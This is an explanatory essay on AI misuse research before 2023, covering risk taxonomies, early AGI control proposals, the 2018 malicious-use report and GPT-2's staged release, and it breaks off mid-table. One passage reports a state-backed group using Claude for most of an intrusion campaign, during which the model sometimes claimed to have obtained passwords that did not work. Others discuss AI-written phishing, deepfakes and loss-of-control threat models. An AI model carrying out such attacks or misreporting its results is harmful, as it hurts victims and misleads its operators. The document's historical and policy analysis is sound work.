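# AI misuse research before 2023 and whether the 2023 governance proposals were new

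## What is said to have changed in 2023

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. For example, a fraudster might clone the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, or a government might use a language model to flood another country's election with invented news. Researchers began to treat misuse as a distinct subject in the late 2010s. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the subject drew the attention of heads of government. Academics, AI companies and campaigners published many proposals for regulating the most capable models, partly out of concern that people might use them to build weapons, attack computer systems or spread disinformation.

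On one reading of this history, 2023 was a turning point. People who had earlier wanted international control of AI were thinking of a machine that did not yet exist, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. They feared losing control of it and designed treaties and agencies for its arrival. In 2023, attention turned to models already on sale and to the harm that ill-intentioned people could soon do with them.

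The claim that concern moved from AGI to misuse in 2023 does not come from any particular author. Maas and Villalobos come close to it in *International AI Institutions* (2023), a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. They distinguish some "relatively early" plans for enforcing rules, including agencies for containing AGI, from those of 2023, but they do not say that concern had moved.

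AGI remained part of the debate in 2023. That spring three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At least two groups had proposed agencies to police AGI years before Llerena (2024) presented a plan for a global AGI regime as among the first of its kind, so there was some older AGI tradition to turn away from. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wanted a single body to deal with both AGI and the "rogue use" of existing frontier systems. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic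 Risk* (2025) said that regulators had so far dealt only with separate risks such as cybersecurity and privacy, and not with the threat to humanity's existence.

So the old worry continued. A weaker claim still needs testing, which is that misuse of existing models moved in 2023 from a minor concern in these proposals towards a central one.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of system

Even the weaker claim conflates how harm comes about with what kind of system is involved. The usual reference on the causes of harm is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article by two political scientists.

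Examples of misuse include deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic photos, videos or recordings that someone might use to disrupt politics or trick people into giving up their passwords. Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Loss of human control over a very capable machine is an extreme example of the same risk.

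Structural risk is harder to see because the harm comes from how AI changes incentives and competition, and it can occur without anyone intending it or any system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their main example from nuclear deterrence, which works only while each side can still strike back after an attack. If AI let one country analyze sensor data well enough to track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country could no longer count on striking back. In a crisis, even a government with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early, and the resulting war might not involve any AI system.

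The distinction matters because misuse, accidents and structural risks have different remedies. Efforts to prevent misuse focus on changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention reviewing AI research before publication as one such measure. Preventing accidents calls for more careful engineers and more reliable systems. Neither approach helps much against a structural risk, because changing one person's behaviour leaves the pressure on everyone else unchanged.

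Real cases do not always fit one category. An accident can have a structural cause, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

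In February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division of AI risk into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field", and objected that it left too much out. This is evidence against the view that concern about misuse began in 2023. But it shows how analysts sorted risks, and is only weak evidence of which risks people wanted a treaty to cover.

They also define misuse broadly, to include any unethical use of AI. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on their work, limits it to uses with a "malicious purpose". The narrower definition is more useful for comparing proposals, because under the broader one almost any text on AI ethics would count as a text about misuse.

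A narrow model does one kind of task, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, learns from broad data and can then do many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. AGI would be more general still, but where general-purpose models end and AGI begins is disputed. Authors can benefit from this vagueness. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines "advanced AI systems" as highly capable and general purpose, which fits both the chatbots of that year and a future superintelligence.

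A technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. General-purpose models are almost inherently dual use, since nobody can list in advance everything they could be used for.

People can worry about the misuse of AGI or about accidents with present-day models. For example, a dictator could use an obedient AGI to oppress people, and a chatbot can give a patient dangerous advice without anyone intending it. The older proposals mix these concerns more than accounts of a shift in 2023 suggest.

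### Proposals for a superhuman machine

The strangest of them comes from Ben Goertzel, a researcher who works on building AGI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) feared an uncontrolled "Singularity", the point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. His remedy was an AGI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a large force of robots. Its makers would program it to prevent dangerous technologies and to hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel admitted that this would need something like a world government. Either one party would install the machine without asking anybody, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had.

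The case for the AI nanny depends on misuse, although the proposal at first seems remote from the debates of 2023. One of its five premises is that advancing technology lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money. As an example, Goertzel imagined a few hundred gifted and disaffected young scientists joining up with terrorists. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel's journal version, likewise justifies the machine in its abstract as protection against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The concern is misuse of advanced technology in general, including AI.

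Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also discussed misuse mostly in connection with biology. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, covered bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and thought that only bioengineering posed an immediate risk of global catastrophe. In 2011 scientists had engineered a strain of bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, and Wilson feared that it might escape from the laboratory or that someone malicious might copy it. Wilson considered AI "nowhere near" that level of danger. Wilson's worry about AI was superintelligence, and the chapter on its risks deals largely with accidents in which a machine malfunctions, rewrites its own code unpredictably or competes with humans for scarce resources. Wilson wrote less about misuse there, warning that some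 people and companies might ignore the principles meant to keep AI friendly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell a peaceful project from a dangerous one, as they did with Iran's nuclear programme. Wilson called all three technologies "susceptible to misuse" only later, when proposing security rules for laboratories.

Under the treaty Wilson proposed, a body of experts modelled on the US Environmental Protection Agency would decide whether a technology gave "reasonable grounds for concern". If it did, states would have to regulate or even prohibit the work until its proponents could rebut the concern. The experts could demand permits and impose bans. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register with an international authority and open their records to its inspectors, and scientists would have to remove the most hazardous details from their publications. For AI, Wilson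 suggested an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controlled weapons. Wilson thus proposed binding international rules that covered AI and guarded against misuse ten years before 2023, although the proposal's detailed arguments about misuse are almost all about viruses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other work to make loss of control a subject of public debate. Its main concern is a machine that pursues goals at odds with human ones and becomes too powerful to stop. Bostrom was more modest than Wilson about international arrangements. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises his argument that countries would do well to start collaborating early, while none of them knows who stands to gain most, but that it is hard to interest them in a project few yet take seriously. Bostrom suggested a "common good principle"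 for the time being, by which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. This principle is aimed at people who would build superintelligence for themselves, and it offers no protection against a machine that escapes. It therefore addresses a worry closer to misuse than to accident, even if Bostrom had no ordinary criminal in mind.

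The same guide includes an objection by Miles Brundage, who later led the 2018 report on malicious use. Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume progress to superintelligence will be easy once it starts. If progress is long and difficult instead, a secret international project makes less sense.

Interest in superintelligence persisted into the next decade. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued that if such machines were coming, policy should give extra weight to general aims such as efficiency and a fair allocation of the gains. Others wanted an agency with real powers. According to Maas and Villalobos, Turchin and others proposed a UN-backed body "functionally equivalent to a world government" to contain AI, while Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a global watchdog to track AGI programmes and halt unlawful ones. Nindler proposed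 an enforcement agency for safe AI research that could, in extreme cases, call on the UN Security Council to authorise force.

Several of these proposals were modelled on the IAEA and so covered misuse, since an atomic bomb does harm when somebody decides to drop it. Nindler's proposed agency was to make sure that nobody used its assistance "to further any military purpose", a phrase from the IAEA's statute.

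Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the origins of that model. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority to control nuclear technology. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win wide support when people believe their existence is at stake, but that such support is fragile and sometimes cynical. They offer these lessons for any technology with "significant risks of misuse and accident", and AI is their leading example. They also note that private companies develop AI and much of the research is public, whereas states built the bomb in secret. They add that the accident risks of AI can seem "fantastic" in a way that those of a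 bomb do not.

This paper can hardly be counted among AGI proposals, because it is a history, recommends no AI body, and mentions misuse before accident.

### Proposals for the AI of the day

Other pre-2023 plans fit the supposed pattern even less well. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) called for an international regulatory agency without giving AGI as the reason. They thought the matter was urgent because of problems that were "already a reality": cryptocurrencies, the hacking of personalised political advertising, self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons. At least the political hacking is misuse in the strict sense. According to Maas and Villalobos, the proposed agency would at first have been only a forum for discussion and standards, hosted by a neutral country and using soft law, or non-binding guidance.

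Also in 2018, Nicolas Miailhe argued for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science for governments, and France and Canada announced plans for one. Such a panel would gather experts to inform governments but would not forbid anything. Luke Kemp and others proposed a panel that would measure and forecast progress in AI and report on its effects every three years. Neither plan depends on concerns about AGI or misuse, and neither does a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which compares the merits of one central AI organisation with those of many scattered ones. They argued that a single body could coordinate policy and carry more political weight, but that it might also be slow and brittle, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none.

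Maas and Villalobos's review also shows that the older plans for agencies with hard powers were mostly about AGI, or dangerous research on the way to it, while plans for the AI of their own day mostly asked for panels, forums and voluntary standards. Anyone who looks only for forerunners of the "IAEA for AI" will therefore find the AGI proposals and may mistake them for the whole of the older debate.

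There are exceptions. Whitfield proposed a UN convention on AI with enforceable rules and an inspection regime, chiefly for military systems. Two years before the 2023 proposals, Simon Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a "red line" against weaponised AI. The term covered both lethal weapons without meaningful human control and systems that might prove uncontrollable, so a single prohibition addressed deliberate harm and loss of control. The agency would also have developed the forensic skill to identify who was responsible for a "rogue" system.

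### Four questions for each text

A date and a title are evidently not enough to place a text on one side or the other of the supposed turn. Four questions do better:

1. Is deliberate misuse the main concern?
2. Is the text about general-purpose models?
3. Does the author expect harm on a mass scale?
4. Does the author want binding or international rules?

The question about scale is included because misuse covers both a forged video that ruins one person and a weapon that kills thousands, but only the weapon is an obvious reason for a treaty. The question about rules separates authors who wanted governments to act, alone or together, from those who relied on researchers and companies to restrain themselves.

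| Text | Misuse the main concern? | General-purpose models? | Mass harm? | Binding or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | In part, and of any advanced technology | No, AGI | Yes | Yes, enforced by a machine |
| Wilson | For biology; for AI it comes second | No, superintelligence | Yes | Yes, a binding treaty |
| Bostrom | No | No, superintelligence | Yes | A shared principle to begin with |
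| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | One concern among several | No, AI at large | Not chiefly | International, but soft law at first |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Jointly with accidents | No, powerful technologies | Yes | The paper studies them and proposes none |

The claim about 2023 has several parts, so one text can support some of them and count against others. Wilson's treaty would have covered the misuse of AI, which counts against the idea that nobody had thought of binding international rules on it. But the same text supports the idea that people feared AI itself mainly as a future superintelligence. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal is evidence that the idea of an international AI body did not depend on fears about AGI, and that such a body could be much weaker than the ones people demanded in 2023. To refute the claim outright, a text from before 2023 would need a yes to all four questions, and none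 of these texts comes close.

The column on general-purpose models, where every answer is no, is weaker evidence of a real change than it appears. When Goertzel, Wilson and Bostrom wrote, nobody had built a general-purpose model that was good enough to misuse. OpenAI's GPT-2, the first language model whose makers held it back for fear of misuse, dates from 2019. A no from 2013 reflects what existed then, and is very little evidence of what Wilson would have feared from a chatbot. The answers on misuse and on rules are a better guide to whether people's concerns changed or only the technology did.

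## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI

The early proposals for international control seldom focused on the misuse of AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) devoted about a hundred pages to it in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They acknowledged that others had raised particular dangers, for example at a US congressional hearing, but wrote that nobody had yet analysed the subject as a whole. Most earlier work on the misuse of AI had dealt with unintended harm, such as bias in algorithms.

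### Earlier work

Phishing tricks people into giving up information or money with a message that looks trustworthy. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one victim and writes a message for that person. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Seymour and Tully presented *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, which described a program that did this on Twitter without a human writer. The program picked users who looked valuable or easy to fool, inferred their interests from their posts, and sent each one a short message with a link. In tests on 90 users, the success rate was between 30 and 66 per cent. Earlier studies had found success rates of 5 to 14 per cent for mass phishing and 45 per cent for spear phishing by hand.

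These figures are rough. Ninety people is a small sample, Seymour and Tully do not explain the wide range, and the comparison figures come from other people's studies, done under different conditions. Twitter also suited the method, because its users were used to bad grammar and shortened links. An earlier program that wrote emails to phishers had drawn 2 responses from 41 messages.

In *Unethical Research*, a very different paper from the field of AI safety, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) asked who might build a harmful AI on purpose. Their list included armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults and even AI safety researchers who wanted to secure their own jobs. They had in mind an AGI or superintelligence that could stage several coups at once or quietly take over whole industries. They thought a board of experts reviewing research proposals could at least slow such work, and they imagined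 a villain bribing a small country to stay out of an "AGI-prevention treaty".

This paper comes closer to the 2023 proposals than anything by Goertzel or Wilson. It is mainly about deliberate misuse, the harm it considers extends to human extinction, and its hypothetical safeguards are international. This is hard to reconcile with a history in which people feared AGI first and misuse later. The paper is not much of a policy proposal, though, because the treaty appears only as an obstacle for the villain. Yampolskiy later co-wrote the 2018 report, which does not cite the paper.

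Brundage and colleagues cited *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan that covered similar topics with more attention to the United States. Allen and Chan looked for lessons in the history of other dual-use technologies. Allen also co-wrote the 2018 report.

Misuse of AI became a news story while the report was still being written. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had used an algorithm to paste the face of the actress Gal Gadot onto a pornographic video. By mid-January 2018, according to Vice, other Reddit users had built an easy-to-use application that did the same. Unlike the phishing experiment, which was a demonstration by security researchers, deepfakes had real victims, and the technique took only weeks to spread from one enthusiast to people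 with no special skill.

### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants discussed possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which measures seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft from the notes and sent it to everyone who had attended.

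The 26 authors came from 14 institutions, according to Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. These included the two university centres, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank). Two authors worked for the security company Endgame.

Many of these people also worried about superintelligence. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn later wrote with Nick Bostrom about policy for it, and Bostrom appears in the report's acknowledgements. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, helped found the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The study of misuse therefore began largely with researchers who worried about superintelligence and had turned to a nearer problem, rather than with a rival camp that found AGI far-fetched. Security experts joined them for their own reasons.

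### From six properties to three changes

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They argued that six general properties of AI would change the threats people face in three ways.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" first discusses AI's potential for both beneficial and harmful use. A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives, so researchers may be unable to avoid harmful applications by choosing harmless projects. AI systems are also efficient and scalable. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and its owner can do more of the task by adding computing power or making copies. For example, a face-recognition program can watch many cameras for far less than it would cost to employ human analysts.

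AI systems already exceeded human ability in chess and Go, and the report found no reason in principle why performance at harmful tasks should stop at the human level. AI can also increase anonymity and psychological distance, since an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene or look at the victim. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish their papers and often their code, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. AI systems also have unsolved weaknesses. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or change a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for something else.

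*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* therefore predicted that, without adequate defences, existing threats would expand. Cheap software that spreads easily lets more people carry out attacks, and scalable software lets each of them attack more often and reach more victims. Distance and anonymity may also make people more willing to attack. New threats would appear where AI does something no human could, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, or where defenders install AI systems with exploitable weaknesses. Attacks would also typically become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

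Spear phishing illustrates the argument. An attacker normally has to choose between sending many crude messages, nearly all of which fail, and writing a few good ones. According to Computerworld, it took five to ten minutes to write one spear phishing email, while Seymour and Tully's program could produce thousands of tweets in seconds or minutes. A person writing emails could therefore send six to twelve an hour and, with a success rate of 45 per cent, get about three to five clicks. A thousand automated tweets would get 300 clicks even at the lowest success rate in the experiment.

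The choice of victims also changes. An attack is worth making when the likely gain, multiplied by the chance of success, justifies the effort. An attacker whose every attempt takes skilled work needs a rich or important victim, but ordinary people become worth targeting once each message takes almost no effort. The attacker also might not need to speak the victim's language.

The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. Twitter would soon have closed an account that sent such messages to everybody, which is why Seymour and Tully's program selected its targets, and a click is only the first step in a theft. Still, the argument does not require a very intelligent machine, because a program that writes slightly worse messages than a skilled criminal can do more damage if it writes thousands of them.

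### Digital, physical and political attacks

Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three domains and illustrated each with short stories. In the main digital story, criminals in eastern Europe use AI to find software flaws for WannaLaugh, a program that locks people out of their phones and laptops. Tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each, and emergency countermeasures then wreck millions more devices.

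"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" identified no publicly documented attack of this kind but judged one likely soon. It based this on a handful of experiments by security researchers, including programs that learned to disguise malicious software from antivirus tools. As evidence on the other side, it noted that the winning program at a 2016 hacking contest for machines, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, did poorly against human experts. Defenders were also already using AI, and the spam filter of a company such as Google protects all its customers at once.

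*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more pessimistic about physical attacks because the defences are expensive. In its hypothetical scenario, someone buys a cleaning robot with cash, hides a bomb in it and lets it join the identical robots at a German ministry, where it recognises the finance minister and explodes. The Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones with human pilots, and software for recognising faces and planning routes was free to download. Airports can afford radar and nets, but protecting crowded streets this way would be too expensive. The report therefore predicted a period in which attack would be much easier than defence. It also argued that governments could set minimum standards more easily for drones than for software, because a single company, DJI, had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market.

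The political domain covers surveillance and deception. An authoritarian government may already collect data on most of its citizens but lack the staff to use it, and AI would let it do so with fewer people. In one fictional scenario, the police arrest an office worker because a prediction system flagged him after he wrote some angry posts and ordered smoke bombs online. In democracies, the report warns of fake videos of politicians and propaganda adapted to each voter. Such fakes could do damage even when few people believe them, because a guilty person could dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery. As an example of a partial remedy, the report notes that Reddit and some pornographic websites began to remove deepfakes, which probably slowed their spread.

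### Recommendations, and many questions

The four recommendations are mild and set no firm rules. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and not impede research unless the benefits justify it. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and contact the people affected when they foresee harmful applications. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience, such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion.

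The report's more radical ideas are in its research agenda, which covers lessons from cybersecurity, different degrees of openness, a culture of responsibility, and technical and policy solutions. Four of the agenda's ideas are directly relevant to later debates about who should have access to AI.

In a pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would consider what might happen if a new capability became widely available, and decide how much to publish. They could release anything from a vague description to the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less they release, the more skill and computing power both criminals and honest researchers need to reproduce the work. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice. They asked whether anyone could tell in advance which capabilities people would abuse, whether AI researchers would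 accept such reviews, and whether it was too early to introduce them.

Central access licensing would let customers use a system through a provider's service without receiving its code. Later researchers developed this idea as structured access. The provider could forbid malicious use in its terms and limit how fast anyone may use the system, which would make mass phishing less profitable. But a patient user might reconstruct the system by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Central access licensing would also leave a few companies with a lot of power, and some people at the workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The authors wanted to know how well a provider could recognise malicious use.

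Under selective sharing, particularly hazardous work would go only to trusted organisations, much as companies already share information about cyberattacks with one another. Members might have to show good security, or agree to random inspections by other members or by an outside agency the group chose. This voluntary arrangement is the closest the report comes to proposing an inspectorate.

The report's last idea was to monitor the resources that AI requires, above all computing hardware, and it cited the monitoring of nuclear material and chemical plants under weapons treaties. A database of the world's computing power could show who was able to carry out AI attacks or defend against them, and it would be useful if governments later wanted enforceable limits on how people use hardware. The report left open whether such a database would be feasible, whether it should include video game consoles,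 and whether it could encourage countries to race for the most computing power. A related passage on secure hardware considered chips that would let nobody copy a trained model without first deleting the original, so that someone could control the number of copies.

The appendix lists about thirty questions on these four ideas alone. Brundage and colleagues explained that they wanted to draw attention to possible measures rather than make specific proposals that might prove unworkable. They were thinking of the failed attempt to control encryption software through export rules under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on the export of weapons and dual-use goods. Like encryption, AI consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses, so they feared that governments would apply the same policy to it.

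### Limits and criticism

The authors considered only technology that existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. The University of Cambridge's launch statement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred more loosely to the coming decade. The authors also left out accidents, mass unemployment, races in which competitors neglect safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, they excluded both accident risk and structural risk.

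"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also leaves human-level AI out of its scope, although it cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought machines would more likely than not surpass people at every task within fifty years. The conclusion returns to the subject in one paragraph, which describes very capable systems that take little expertise to use and have a "just add your own goals" property, meaning that someone could hack or build one and direct it to a dangerous end. The report says such systems might do damage of an unprecedented kind and scale, and it calls for preparations to begin at once. The passage connects powerful AI with misuse, two worries that the story of a turn in 2023 treats as separate, because the powerful system does what it is told and the danger comes from whoever instructs it.

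Reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take the report's warnings. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, called the report a "sometimes lurid laundry list" of malicious uses. Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, thought the report overstated the danger. He told Gizmodo that criminals already used simple machine learning, but that they succeeded because organisations neglected basic security. He said developing AI was too expensive for most criminals, and he expected it to add no substantial digital risk for at least five years. Gizmodo's writer thought that was too optimistic.

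Peter Eckersley, who co-wrote the report, agreed with part of this criticism. He told E-Commerce Times that insecure computers needed "massive new investments", with or without AI. The two sides differed on cost. Kolochenko assumed that criminals would have to develop AI themselves, whereas the report's point about diffusion was that they could use what others had published.

Alan Smeaton, a professor of computing in Dublin, welcomed the report but thought it impossible to regulate uses of AI that nobody can anticipate. In Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), he also complained that the report had not distinguished which aspects of data misuse governments could regulate and which they could not. That objection is fair, since the report left many policy questions open. Another objection is stated in the title of Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent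 Us From Making It Better*. Brundage and colleagues had partly answered it in the report by stressing the benefits of openness and warning that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping commercial secrets.

### The forecasts and the record since

Kolochenko's five-year period ended in February 2023, and he was more accurate about timing than Gizmodo acknowledged, although one predicted technique arrived early. In 2019 a British energy company lost about $243,000 after a caller imitated the voice of its parent company's chief executive, and the company's insurer believed the caller had used AI. But ordinary cybercriminals had little need for AI in those years.

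The report's digital forecasts look much better in light of events after 2023. The report suggested that a machine might "perhaps eventually" pass for another person in a video chat. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. The same year Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people. Emails that a language model had researched and written by itself got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic ones. This is better evidence than the Twitter experiment because the human and automated messages went out under the same conditions.

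In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, at times claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that AI would remove the labour shortage, and here it did, though for a well-funded state group rather than a novice. The case also partly answers their question about central access, because Anthropic did recognise the malicious use, but only after the attacks had begun.

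The 2018 report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also left this open but found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

The record on physical attacks is more mixed. Belfield, one of the report's authors, mentioned two early cases in a later article, *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* Venezuela's government said someone had tried to assassinate its president with drones, a claim Belfield thought was probably propaganda, and British police were unable to deal with a drone at Gatwick airport for several days. Neither case is evidence about AI, since a person could have flown the drones by remote control.

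Weapons have become more autonomous in war than in terrorism. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software can hold on to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and the 2018 report had named jamming as a reason to use autonomous machines. Attacks by small groups and individuals, the report's main concern in this domain, have still depended mainly on human pilots and older weapons. The report anticipated that AI would help such attackers by guiding machines, but some have used it for information instead. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and the police said that he had consulted ChatGPT while planning the attack.

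### The report and the four questions

To the question whether misuse is the main concern, the answer is plainly yes.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not treat language models as a distinct kind of system with many possible misuses, which is unsurprising a year before GPT-2. Each system in its stories has a narrow job, such as recognising a face or finding a software flaw. The report noted that the underlying techniques were often general purpose, and it discussed chatbots and machine-written news. It came closest to describing a general-purpose model in the paragraph about systems to which anyone could add goals.

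"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" partly covers mass harm. In its WannaLaugh scenario, tens of millions of victims lose money and devices, but not their lives. The report mentions an attack on a facility for weapons of mass destruction as the gravest kind of harm, but also the least likely, because the owners of such facilities can afford good defences. Biological and chemical weapons otherwise appear only in comparisons with how other fields review publications, restrict exports or monitor factories. The reference list includes a 2017 paper on planning chemical syntheses with neural networks, but AI doesn't help anyone make a poison or a pathogen in any of the scenarios.

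The authors considered binding or international rules but did not propose any. They thought regulation might be necessary to protect people who cannot protect themselves. They also discussed the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where they expected opposition from important states to prevent a strong ban. At the launch, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another author, said that the report suggested what "laws and international regulations" might help, which overstated its contents. The appendix has only one question about international agreements on AI security, which is whether anyone should consider them.

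## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should publish less of a result that others could misuse. A year later, three of them (Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) faced that question at OpenAI over its language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions at intervals and the full model in November. In this procedure, which OpenAI called staged release, a developer publishes versions of a model in order of size and uses the time between them to study the risks.

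### A model with no particular task

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. To write, a program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 learned to make these estimates from 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the pages came from links posted on Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users, a crude sign that somebody had found them worth reading. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

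OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from the web. It could also answer questions, translate and summarise a little without being trained for those tasks, because people do them in writing on the web and predicting that writing takes some of the same skill. On the Winograd Schema test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent without special training. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and people score above 92 per cent. GPT-2 remained well behind specialised systems in translation and summarising.

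GPT-2's prose attracted more attention than its benchmark scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered searching the output of similar networks in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. GPT-2 could continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns for several paragraphs. It was still unreliable. OpenAI found that about half the samples were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit, and far fewer on technical ones. The model also sometimes described fires burning under water.

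The phishing program and deepfake software of previous years each did one job, so it was easy to see how a criminal might use them. GPT-2 could write a news report, an email or a rant, and its users could adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want. OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews as a research demonstration, and the resulting program could also produce fake reviews with any chosen star rating. OpenAI listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate, so it tried to prevent misuse mainly by controlling who got the model.

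OpenAI worried more about the cost of disinformation than about the quality of the writing. Governments already paid people to run fake accounts and harass opponents, and OpenAI thought that text generators, together with faked images, audio and video, would make such disinformation much cheaper. The 2018 report had made the same argument about spear phishing.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI said it withheld the model because it was concerned that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, acknowledged that it might be wrong, and knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication norms, meaning shared expectations about which results,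 code and models to publish, delay or withhold.

Press coverage went further than OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, mentioned a flurry of coverage about research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not occur in the announcement. OpenAI had expressed uncertainty about large language models in general. The phrase turned this into a confident judgement on GPT-2, which is much easier to ridicule when no disaster follows. OpenAI had itself raised the danger, though, by publishing a list of harmful uses alongside some impressive samples.

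| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
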